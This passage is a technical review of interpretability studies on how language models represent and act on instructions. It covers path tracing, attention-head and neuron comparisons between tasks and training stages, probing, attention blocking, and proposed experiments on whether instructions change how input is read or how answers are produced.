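If a model only multiplied vectors by fixed matrices and added the results, its output would be the sum of the contributions of all paths. The nonlinear function inside each MLP prevents this. Bigoulaeva and colleagues therefore replace it with a matrix D that has the same effect on the current input:

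MLP(x) = W2 · D · W1 · x

For ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, D has a 1 on its diagonal for each positive entry of W1 · x and a 0 for every other entry. If W1 · x is (3, −2), both ReLU and D give (3, 0). If another input makes W1 · x equal to (3, 1), ReLU gives (3, 1), but the old D still gives (3, 0). The replacement is therefore valid only near the input it was made for.

The rest of the method works as follows:

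1. Run the prompt and fix the attention weights, the D matrices and the rescaling steps at their values in that run.
2. At each token, keep only each head's link to the token it attends to most.
3. Multiply the matrices along a path to get a single matrix P, and apply it to the starting vector e of the path's first token. The path's contribution to the logits is U · P · e, where U is the unembedding.
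4. Keep the path if this contribution alone ranks the correct answer in the top 100.

Even with one link per head, 34 options in each of 16 layers give about 3 × 10²⁴ paths to the final token. The paper gives no further rule for narrowing the search. It reports at most a few thousand high-ranking paths per token.

### Similar heads in early layers, different heads later

Earlier tokens have more possible routes to the end of the prompt, so if high-ranking paths were spread at random, their number should fall from the first token to the last. In most tasks, it instead peaks at the last instruction token, which a random spread would not explain.

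Bigoulaeva and colleagues then recorded how often each head appeared in a high-ranking path from that token, using 100 queries per task. In layers 0 to 3 of OLMo 2 1B, the pattern was nearly identical for the comparative, antonym and colour tasks, but it differed between tasks in later layers. They conclude that the early layers build instruction vectors in much the same way for every instruction, and that each vector then leads to a different circuit.

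The "can fly" task, in which the most high-ranking paths start at the first full stop, was an exception here too. Head activity at that full stop closely resembled activity at the colour instruction's full stop, while activity at the last full stop differed markedly from both. This fits the researchers' view that the first sentence is already a complete instruction.

But the two similar full stops are also at almost the same position, and both follow a question about an animal. Putting the second sentence first would help separate these explanations: "Print 'yes' or 'no'. Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly." The question would then end at the last full stop. If head activity there resembled head activity in the colour task, the completed question would explain the similarity better than the position.

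### What the traced paths can support

Path tracing divides a run's output into contributions. It does not change the run, so it cannot show that the model needs a particular head or that the instruction vector selected it.

A path from the full stop begins with the vector for the full stop, which is the same in every prompt. If a head copies information from "antonym" to the full stop in layer 2, and another head passes it on later, that contribution belongs to a path that starts at "antonym". The number of paths starting at the full stop therefore doesn't measure how much information about the task passes through it. It would be better to count all the paths that pass through the full stop at, say, layer 4.

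The task can still influence paths from the full stop by changing where heads attend and which MLP neurons are active. This is compatible with circuit selection, but the measure also depends on the answer, since a path counts if it favours "cold" in the antonym prompt or "hotter" in the comparative prompt. The two results could therefore show different late heads even if the instruction had no effect on the circuit. Researchers could check this by scoring "hotter" in the antonym prompt. If the heads then resembled those in the comparative prompt, the choice of answer token would explain the difference.

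Following only the strongest link could also favour full stops if they attract attention regardless of the instruction. A full stop after an unrelated sentence would be a suitable control. The paper describes the similarities between tasks without giving a numerical score, so it would also help to know how much head activity varies between two wordings of the same instruction.

A more direct test would combine path tracing with patching. A researcher could copy the activation at the full stop from the antonym prompt into the comparative prompt and check whether the later heads switch to the antonym pattern. Disabling those heads should then hurt performance on antonyms more than on comparatives.

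### Heads for instructions and heads for examples

Evidence from interventions exists for a different contrast, between prompts that give instructions and prompts that give examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson and colleagues ranked attention heads separately for each kind by their effect on the probability of the correct answer.

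The two lists of 20 top heads shared 7 heads in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, and 4 in both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The overlap is small but well above chance. Two random lists of 20 from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 heads on average.

Comparing only the top 20 heads may understate the overlap. The top heads for examples had much larger effects than those for instructions, which suggests that instruction processing is spread over more heads. When many heads have similar small effects, chance has more influence on which ones reach the top 20.

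Davidson and colleagues also built function vectors from heads chosen with one kind of prompt, instructions or examples, and outputs recorded with the other. Both combinations did worse than the ordinary vectors. Accuracy usually fell less when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from examples than in the reverse case. The exception was base models tested on prompts with shuffled examples.

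They conclude that the heads used for instructions also play a minor role in learning from examples, while the heads used for examples are less useful for instructions. However, the two combinations differ in their outputs as well as their heads, so part of the asymmetry could arise because examples produce a stronger task signal.

These lists cannot show whether antonyms and comparatives use different heads, because the researchers selected one set of heads across many tasks. The vectors for different tasks therefore differ only in what those heads output. The vectors' success shows that a fixed set of heads can carry information about many tasks, although each task may also have heads of its own.

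### The same head with different outputs

Yang and colleagues give examples of heads whose outputs change with the task. They applied the unembedding to each head's output and looked for words that describe the task. The table shows two heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Head | Prompt | Words matching its output |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 13, head 22 | "The antonym of push is" | "opposite", "reverse" |
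| Layer 13, head 22 | "dog: dogs; shoe: shoes; mouse:" | "multiple", "extended" |
| Layer 16, head 25 | "The capital city of Japan is" | "cities", "towns" |
| Layer 16, head 25 | "The company that produces Mini E is" | "companies", "firms" |

An attention head is called a lexical task head for a given task if at least one of its top ten words is on a prepared list in at least 10% of prompts of a given style. Similar tasks, such as recalling different facts, shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones.

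For a single task, an average of 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and examples. This is much higher than the overlap of 4 out of 20 that Davidson and colleagues found in 8B models, but Yang and colleagues selected heads by the words their outputs resembled, while Davidson and colleagues selected them by their effect on the answer. A model could use some heads for both kinds of prompt and others for only one.

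Patching in the lexical task heads' outputs recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so most of the mechanism may be elsewhere for some tasks. The method also misses heads that represent the task in a form that does not resemble words.

Yang and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing circuit selection. They identified retrieval heads, whose outputs resemble the answer rather than the task. On prompts that the model had answered incorrectly, they replaced the lexical task heads' outputs with amplified averages of those heads' outputs on successful prompts. This corrected some of the answers. As they increased the amplification, more retrieval heads produced the right answer, and each raised that answer's logit by more.

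The task signal therefore affects what later heads contribute, as circuit selection requires. But this doesn't show that different tasks use different retrieval heads, because the same heads could retrieve either a capital or a currency, depending on the signal they receive.

More than one task can also be active at once. In the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", "North Korea" could be either the product's producer or its country. The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Ambiguous examples like this weakened the lexical task heads for producers and strengthened those for countries. An instruction may therefore change the balance between circuits instead of selecting only one.

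### A general mechanism or separate skills

Even if tasks such as antonyms and comparatives use different components, a model could have a general mechanism that checks whether it is following an instruction. In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) looked for such a mechanism in three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their nine tasks ranged from writing a given number of words to using a formal style.

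They trained probes to distinguish responses that followed the instruction from those that did not, using one specialist probe for each of nine tasks and a general probe for all nine. The table compares the general probe's accuracy with the specialists' average, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Average of specialists | General probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 75% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 72% |
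| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 71% | 63% |

These figures average over different layers, positions and types of probe. The general probe still scored higher than the specialist for judging the topic in all three models.

Rocchetti and Ferrara also tested whether the probes for different tasks rely on the same directions. For one task, they repeatedly trained a linear classifier and removed the direction it used, until accuracy fell below 55%. They then removed all these directions from another task's activations and measured:

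normalised drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5)

For example, if accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, the drop would be 0.25. Most pairs of tasks had little effect on each other, and the effects were often one-sided. Removing the general probe's directions hardly affected most specialists.

The researchers conclude that instruction following coordinates many separate skills rather than depending on a universal mechanism. The results are better evidence about the probes than about the model. A specialist probe can combine a general signal with clues such as the length of the response, so it could outperform the general probe even if the model had a general mechanism. Removing the directions changed the probes' accuracy, but the researchers did not test whether the model then followed instructions less well.

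The researchers also ran a fixed collection of responses through each model, some written by other models and some taken as sentences from existing texts. This affects another conclusion, that models monitor an instruction while writing instead of planning in advance. The probes were close to chance before the response began. But causal masking prevents earlier activations from containing information about a response supplied later by someone else, so this result would be expected even if the model had planned its own response.

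### What post-training changes

Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that base models can form task-specific instruction vectors, but that these vectors can select circuits only after instruction tuning. Their patching results support the first claim. In the 1B base model, pasting the full stop's activation before a bare query helped at least as much as in the SFT and DPO models on all four tasks. The second claim needs evidence that the later heads differ between tasks in the tuned models but not in the base model, and the text describes no such comparison.

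The February 2026 tables show that training changed which layers are most useful to patch. For each task, the table below counts how many of the ten best patches two training stages share. It leaves out the colour task for the 7B models, where patching had almost no effect.

| Models compared | Antonym | Comparative | Colour | Ability to fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B base and SFT | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
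| 1B SFT and DPO | 9 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 7B base and SFT | 2 | 0 | – | 6 |
| 7B SFT and DPO | 4 | 6 | – | 7 |

In the 1B models, SFT replaced almost all of the best patches, while DPO kept most of them. There are 136 possible patches of one or two layers, so two random lists of ten patches would have 0.7 in common on average. The 7B models show the same pattern for comparatives, a weaker one for antonyms, and almost none for flying.

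These counts can exaggerate both changes and similarities, because many patches have nearly equal effects and a single useful layer can appear in several pairs. They also don't show whether SFT changed how the model forms the instruction vector or how later layers use it. Patching the SFT model's full-stop activation into the base model, and vice versa, would help distinguish these possibilities.

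Davidson and colleagues found that post-training mainly affected the heads used for instructions. In base models, the heads that ranked highly only for instructions were several layers deeper, on average, than those that ranked highly only for examples. In the tuned models, the two groups were at almost the same depth. Training did not change how similar the shared heads' outputs were for instructions and examples. In OLMo 2 7B, SFT and DPO affected the instruction vectors, but the final reinforcement learning stage made little difference to them. Instruction vectors from a model's tuned version improved the base model's accuracy in three cases, including OLMo 2 7B, but had little effect or slightly reduced accuracy in the Llama 3.2 models.

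### Two models reading one prompt

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version on the same prompt to find which weight changes from training produced these differences. They copied the weights of one component, either an attention head or a single MLP neuron, from the tuned model into the base model.

To measure the effect, they first used the subtraction method of Stolfo and colleagues to find a direction for each instruction in the tuned model. Let F be the similarity between this direction and a model's activation at a chosen layer and token. The effect of copying component c is then:

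effect(c) = (F(base with tuned c) − F(base)) / (F(tuned) − F(base))

If F is 0.2 in the base model and 0.6 in the tuned model, and copying one neuron's weights from the tuned model into the base model raises F to 0.3, that neuron accounts for a quarter of the difference.

Sun and colleagues used six constraints from IFEval, such as avoiding commas or answering entirely in capital letters. They also copied activations from the tuned model into the base model, still using the same prompt. For the capital-letters task, the two methods gave different results:

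| Method | Most important components | Effect of disabling them | Effect of adding them to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying activations | Mainly heads in the middle layers | Performance falls sharply | These heads restore little |
| Copying weights | Mainly neurons in the early layers | Performance falls even more | These neurons restore much more |

The researchers suggest that changes in the early neurons let the model detect the instruction. The middle-layer heads then collect and pass on this information, and neurons in later layers turn it into output. This would explain why the heads are necessary but not sufficient, since without the tuned neurons they have little of the right information to collect.

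The same division of labour appeared in all six tasks, but the tasks seem to share only some of the individual components. When Sun and colleagues restored the 2,000 early neurons that mattered most for one task, performance usually recovered most on that task and partly on others.

This partly conflicts with the idea that early processing is the same for every instruction, but the two studies measured different things. Bigoulaeva and colleagues compared attention heads, and two tasks could use the same early heads while activating different neurons.

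The results for neurons in larger models are less certain. Testing every neuron exactly took about 25 hours for a 3B model and 20 days for a 13B model, so Sun and colleagues also estimated the effects from gradients, which took less than half a minute. The estimated and exact lists of the top 1,000 neurons overlapped by 80% in the 3B model but only 49% in the 13B model. The study also excluded IFEval tasks that did not yield a reliable direction, and these might work differently.

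Comparing two models on one prompt avoids the differences in wording that complicate a contrastive task pair. But it can find only what training changed. If a base model already produces antonyms well, many of the components it uses may be almost the same in the tuned model, so copying their weights from one model to the other would have little effect.

Combining the two designs would show whether the changes are specific to a task. A researcher could find the neurons whose tuned weights most improve the base model's antonyms and, separately, those that most improve its comparatives, then put each set's tuned weights into the base model and test it on both tasks. If each set improved its own task much more than the other, training would have changed partly separate components for the two instructions.

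## Whether instructions change how the input is read or how the answer is produced

An instruction such as "state its antonym" could affect the answer in two ways. It could change how the model processes "hot", for instance by adding more information about opposites to the vector at that word. Or the model could process "hot" the same way whatever the task and use the instruction only when it produces the answer. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing* that the second description fits current models better.

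They take the distinction from psychology, which separates understanding language from producing it, and apply it to token positions. Activations at the input tokens (the text to be judged) represent reading, and activations at the output tokens represent production. They accept that this is approximate, since the upper layers at the input tokens may already contribute to producing the answer.

### Five judgements, three kinds of prompt

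The study used five yes-or-no tasks, with 5,000 texts for each:

| Task | What the model judges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Whether a text is grammatical | "The patients care for Adam" or "The patient care for Adam" |
| StereoSet | Whether it contains a stereotype | A "strong" or a "weak" mover carries a couch |
| oLMpics | Whether its reasoning is consistent | Something is "not manly" or "really manly", and also "really unmanly" |
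| EWOK | Whether it is plausible | Ali, who is 35 years older than Wei, is Wei's parent or Wei's child |
| ToM | Whether its last sentence follows from the story | A banana is in the basket where someone put it, or in a cupboard |

Waldis and colleagues kept the text fixed and put the instruction before the text, put it after the text, or replaced the instruction with four worked examples. Causal masking prevents an instruction placed after the text from affecting the input tokens, so this prompt is a natural baseline for the other two.

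They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. At each layer, they averaged the vectors over the input tokens and trained a linear probe to predict the correct judgement, then did the same for the output tokens. They also compared the probes with control tasks and with nonlinear probes, which gave similar patterns.

Across the three kinds of prompt, the input probe's accuracy varied by at most ±0.7 percentage points and the output probe's by at most ±2.2. The researchers then used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, to compare probe accuracy with the accuracy of the models' answers. The correlation was −0.15 for the input tokens and 0.62 for the output tokens.

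The negative value doesn't mean that models answer worse when they represent the text better. It compares results across different models, tasks and prompts. For individual texts within each task, both correlations were positive:

| Task | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| StereoSet | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| oLMpics | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| EWOK | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| ToM | 0.15 | 0.22 |

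The values may be higher for the output tokens because a probe can match the model's answer just by detecting the word "yes" or "no". If the researchers took these vectors at the positions of the generated words, the lowest layers there mostly represent the word itself. Consistent with this, the output probe matched the answer most closely in the early layers and less closely in deeper ones. Probing the last token of the prompt, before the model has given an answer, would avoid this problem.

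### Blocking attention

To test whether the instruction affects the answer through the input tokens, Waldis and colleagues blocked attention. An attention head turns a list of scores into weights with the softmax function. *Instruction Anchor* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, describes the usual method, which is to add minus infinity to the score of each link to be removed:

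weights = softmax(scores + M), where M is −∞ for a blocked link and 0 for the others

Suppose an attention head at "hot" gives scores of 2, 1 and 0 to "antonym", the full stop and "hot". The softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Blocking the link to "antonym" changes the weights to 0, 0.73 and 0.27. The head now takes no information from "antonym" and more from the other two tokens, and either effect could change the answer. Blocking the same number of random links is a useful control.

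Waldis and colleagues used the prompts with the instruction first and compared two interventions. Blocking the links from the instruction to the input tokens lowered the accuracy of the answers by 4 percentage points, while blocking the links from the instruction to all later tokens, including the input, lowered it by 58. Both interventions lowered the accuracy of the input probe by the same 0.8 points because they block the same links into the input tokens, and causal masking keeps later tokens from affecting the input tokens. The second intervention lowered the accuracy of the output probe by 3 points.

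The drop of 58 points exaggerates how much information about the judgement was lost. Blocking reduced average accuracy from about 66% to about 8%. Guessing "yes" or "no" would give about 50% if half of the texts were acceptable, so the models had probably stopped answering "yes" or "no" in most cases. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that blocking may have removed information about the answer format. Each instruction contains a question and a request to answer only "yes" or "no", so researchers could block only the question.

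The overall drop of 4 points also combines very different results across tasks. Accuracy fell by 13 points on BLiMP, barely changed on oLMpics and EWOK, and rose by 6 on ToM. So for grammar, it did matter whether the input tokens could attend to the instruction.

Even if accuracy did not drop after the first intervention, the instruction might still change how the model reads the text. The output tokens can still attend directly to the instruction, which may be enough for the model to answer even if it normally also uses information from the input tokens. It would help to add a third intervention that stops only the tokens after the text from attending to the instruction. If accuracy stayed high, the input tokens must have passed on what the model needed.

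*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) reports a similar test on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. When the question came after the image, blocking attention from the answer position to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. When the question came first, the same block had no effect, but blocking attention to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. In that case, the question's content must have reached the answer through other tokens. These could include the image tokens, which had already attended to the question, and any text between the image and the answer.

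### Unrelated instructions, swapped labels and training

In an appendix, Waldis and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated one, asking whether the text contained the letter "a" a certain number of times. They still probed for the original judgement, such as whether the text was grammatical. Probe accuracy fell by 10 points at the output tokens but only 2 at the input tokens. This supports their view, since the models represented properties like grammaticality almost as clearly at the input tokens when the prompt asked about something else.

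They also changed what the answers meant. In some prompts the model had to say "no" for an acceptable text and "yes" for an unacceptable one, and in others "apple" or "banana". Reversing "yes" and "no" throughout lowered answer accuracy by 20.9 points. According to the appendix text, the probes changed little at either position, although a figure caption describes a substantial change at the output tokens. If the probes did stay accurate, the models may often have made the right judgement but answered with the usual word for it.

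Probes could extract more information from larger models at both the input and output tokens, but the gain was greater at the output tokens. As Qwen 2.5 grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the information increased by 46% at the output tokens and 30% at the input tokens. For OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion, it increased by 30% and 20%. Larger models therefore also represented the input text better.

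Instruction-tuned models had nearly the same probe accuracy as base models at the input tokens, but clearly higher accuracy at the output tokens. Waldis and colleagues relate this to the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the idea that later training mainly changes how a model expresses what it has already learned. Laubrock's experiment on German texts also found that the effects of fine-tuning transferred through the tokens after the text. But a base model may not answer "yes" or "no" at all, and a probe at its output tokens would then have less to detect.

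### One property per dataset

The probes for each dataset were used to detect a single property. For BLiMP, that property was grammaticality, which was also the subject of the task in all three main prompts, though the prompts differed in where and how they conveyed the task. The results therefore show that stating a task before the text hardly helps a probe detect the answer to that task, but not whether a model represents the same text differently under two tasks.

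The instruction may not help much with some of these judgements. Registering the error in "the patient care" is useful for predicting text, so a model may do it whether or not the prompt asks about grammar. Equal probe accuracy also doesn't mean the vectors are the same, since a property can be equally easy to detect in two different sets of vectors.

The test with the unrelated instruction is closer to a contrastive task pair, because the model sees the same text with two different questions. But the researchers probed only for grammaticality under both instructions, and a full pair would also require probing for the number of "a"s under both. If each property were easier to detect when the prompt asked for it, this would suggest that the instruction had changed how the model read the text.

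Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, ran a related test on the spelling of single words, using 16 models. They trained probes on the tokens of a word such as "cat" in three prompts:

- **Question first:** "The last letter of the word 'cat' is"
- **Word first:** "In the word 'cat', the last letter is"
- **No question:** "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence."

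The vectors at "cat" in the second prompt cannot depend on the question, because the question comes later. The difference between the second and third prompts therefore shows how much the opening words alone affect the probe. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points, measured at the word's last token.

| Property | Question first minus word first | Models where it rose | Word first minus no question |
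|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | +0.7 | 11 of 16 | −1.4 |
| Last letter | +2.1 | 11 of 16 | +4.1 |
| Most frequent letter | +1.9 | 15 of 16 | +2.0 |
| Word length | +8.9 | 16 of 16 | +6.3 |

Changing "The" to "In the" affected accuracy on letters about as much as asking the question did, or more, so Acharya and colleagues treat the experiment as a null result. Word length, which was not part of their main prediction, is a possible exception. About 70% of the information about letters was already in the tokens' starting vectors, so the question could add little. But without the question, length was hardly detectable at the word beyond what its letters reveal. An instruction may change how the model reads a word mainly when the model has to work something out about that word.

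The question clearly mattered at the answer position. For the last letter, about 70% of its effect appeared only when the prompt asked for the last letter, while asking about another property of the word's spelling added 8%. For the four properties most sensitive to the question, the effect grew with model size, but only in the later layers. This agrees with Waldis and colleagues' account, although this evidence also comes from probes and doesn't show that the models use the information.

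The strongest evidence on the other side comes from interventions. In the list experiments of Sen Sharma and colleagues, when the prompt asked for a fruit before giving the list, the model marked the matching item, and moving the mark changed the answer. The question therefore changed how the model read the input in these experiments, and the model used the result. These prompts required choosing among several items, where marking each one in advance saves work later.

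*Prompt repetition* provides weak evidence, based only on model behaviour. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that giving several commercial models the whole prompt twice improved results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened none. Repetition places the second copy of the input after the question, which could change how the model reads it. But the question also appears again after the input, so the gain could instead come from a change in how the model produces the answer.

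### An experiment at the query word

The adjective pair could test the two views more directly, with small changes to the prompts:

- "Given an adjective, state its antonym. hot. Answer:"
- "Given an adjective, state its comparative. hot. Answer:"

The original prompts end in "hot", so the model reads the query and predicts the answer at the same position. Adding "Answer:" puts these two steps at different positions. Removing "form" gives the instructions the same number of words.

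The vectors at "hot" will differ between the two prompts in any case, because the preceding words differ. The test is whether they differ in a way that suits the task. Researchers could probe for two properties of each adjective, one relevant to each instruction:

| Adjective | Comparative | Antonym |
|---|---|---|
| hot | Ending: "hotter" | Different word: "cold" |
| fair | Ending: "fairer" | Prefix: "unfair" |
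| expensive | "More": "more expensive" | Different word: "cheap" |
| honest | "More": "more honest" | Prefix: "dishonest" |

Let A(p, t) be the probe's accuracy for property p under instruction t, measured at the adjective on words that were not in the training data. The average advantage of the relevant instruction is:

gain = ½ · [A(comp, comp) − A(comp, ant) + A(ant, ant) − A(ant, comp)]

If the four accuracies were 90%, 84%, 80% and 72%, the gain would be 7 points. An instruction that made both properties equally easier to detect would not change the gain. This removes part of the problem with opening words that Acharya and colleagues found. Researchers would still need to repeat the test with other wordings and compare the probes with classifiers given only the adjective's spelling. The form of the comparative depends largely on the word's length, so a probe might detect it almost perfectly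 under both instructions, in which case researchers could conclude little from a gain of zero.

Patching would show whether the model uses any difference. Researchers could take the vectors at "hot" from the antonym prompt, at every layer, and paste them over "hot" in the comparative prompt. They would do this once with attention intact and once with the links blocked from the instruction to all tokens after "hot". The two views predict different results:

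| Test | The instruction changes the reading of "hot" | The instruction acts only on production |
|---|---|---|
| Probes at "hot" | Positive gain | No gain |
| Patch "hot", attention intact | The answer moves towards "cold" | The answer stays "hotter" |
| Block the later links, no patch | The answer is often still "hotter" | The model does neither task reliably |
| Block the later links and patch "hot" | The answer becomes "cold" | The patch makes little difference |

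The last row matters most because, with attention intact, the words of the comparative instruction could outweigh a real difference at "hot". Once the later tokens cannot attend to those words, information about the task has to come through the adjective or the full stop after it. The full stop can also attend to the instruction unless the researcher blocks that attention too.

An answer of "cold" would still leave one ambiguity. The vectors at "hot" might contain a changed representation of the word, or only a copy of the signal "antonym" that later tokens pick up. To distinguish these, researchers could estimate the signal from another adjective and paste in:

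h(comparative, hot) + h(antonym, tall) − h(comparative, tall)

If this worked as well as the real vectors, "hot" was probably passing on a general task signal. If only the real vectors produced "cold", the model had probably combined the task with this particular word.

### Summarising early and acting late

Waldis and colleagues' conclusion is compatible with the eager processing that Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe, in which the model summarises the instruction at the full stop, before the query appears. The model can form this summary early and use it later, because every token after the full stop can attend to the vectors computed there. The token that produces the answer can take the task from the full stop and the meaning from "hot", even if the summary never changed the vectors at "hot".

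Suppose the full stop represents "antonym" by layer 3 and "hot" has its usual meaning by layer 8. At the final colon, a head in layer 10 attends to the full stop, a head in layer 12 attends to "hot", and later layers turn the combination into "cold". Blocking attention from "hot" to the instruction would have little effect, but blocking attention to the instruction from all later tokens would remove the model's access to the task. Pasting the full stop's vector before a query with no instruction could still help the model do the task. The main results of both studies would therefore hold in the same model.

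The patching experiment by Bigoulaeva and colleagues cannot show which step the summary affects, because their prompts end in the query. The patch could change how the model reads "hot", how it produces the answer, or both. Pola and Balasubramanian's experiments cannot distinguish these possibilities either, because their prompts put the content before the instruction.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) traces how a request moves between tokens in a model that processes images and text. Up to layer 19, the request was at a token that named a shape. A pointer to the answer appeared at that token around layer 20 and at a later colon in layers 23 to 29. From layer 30, the colon carried the answer letter. Patching any single token between the shape and the colon never changed the answer, which suggests that none of those tokens was essential on its own for passing the request on.
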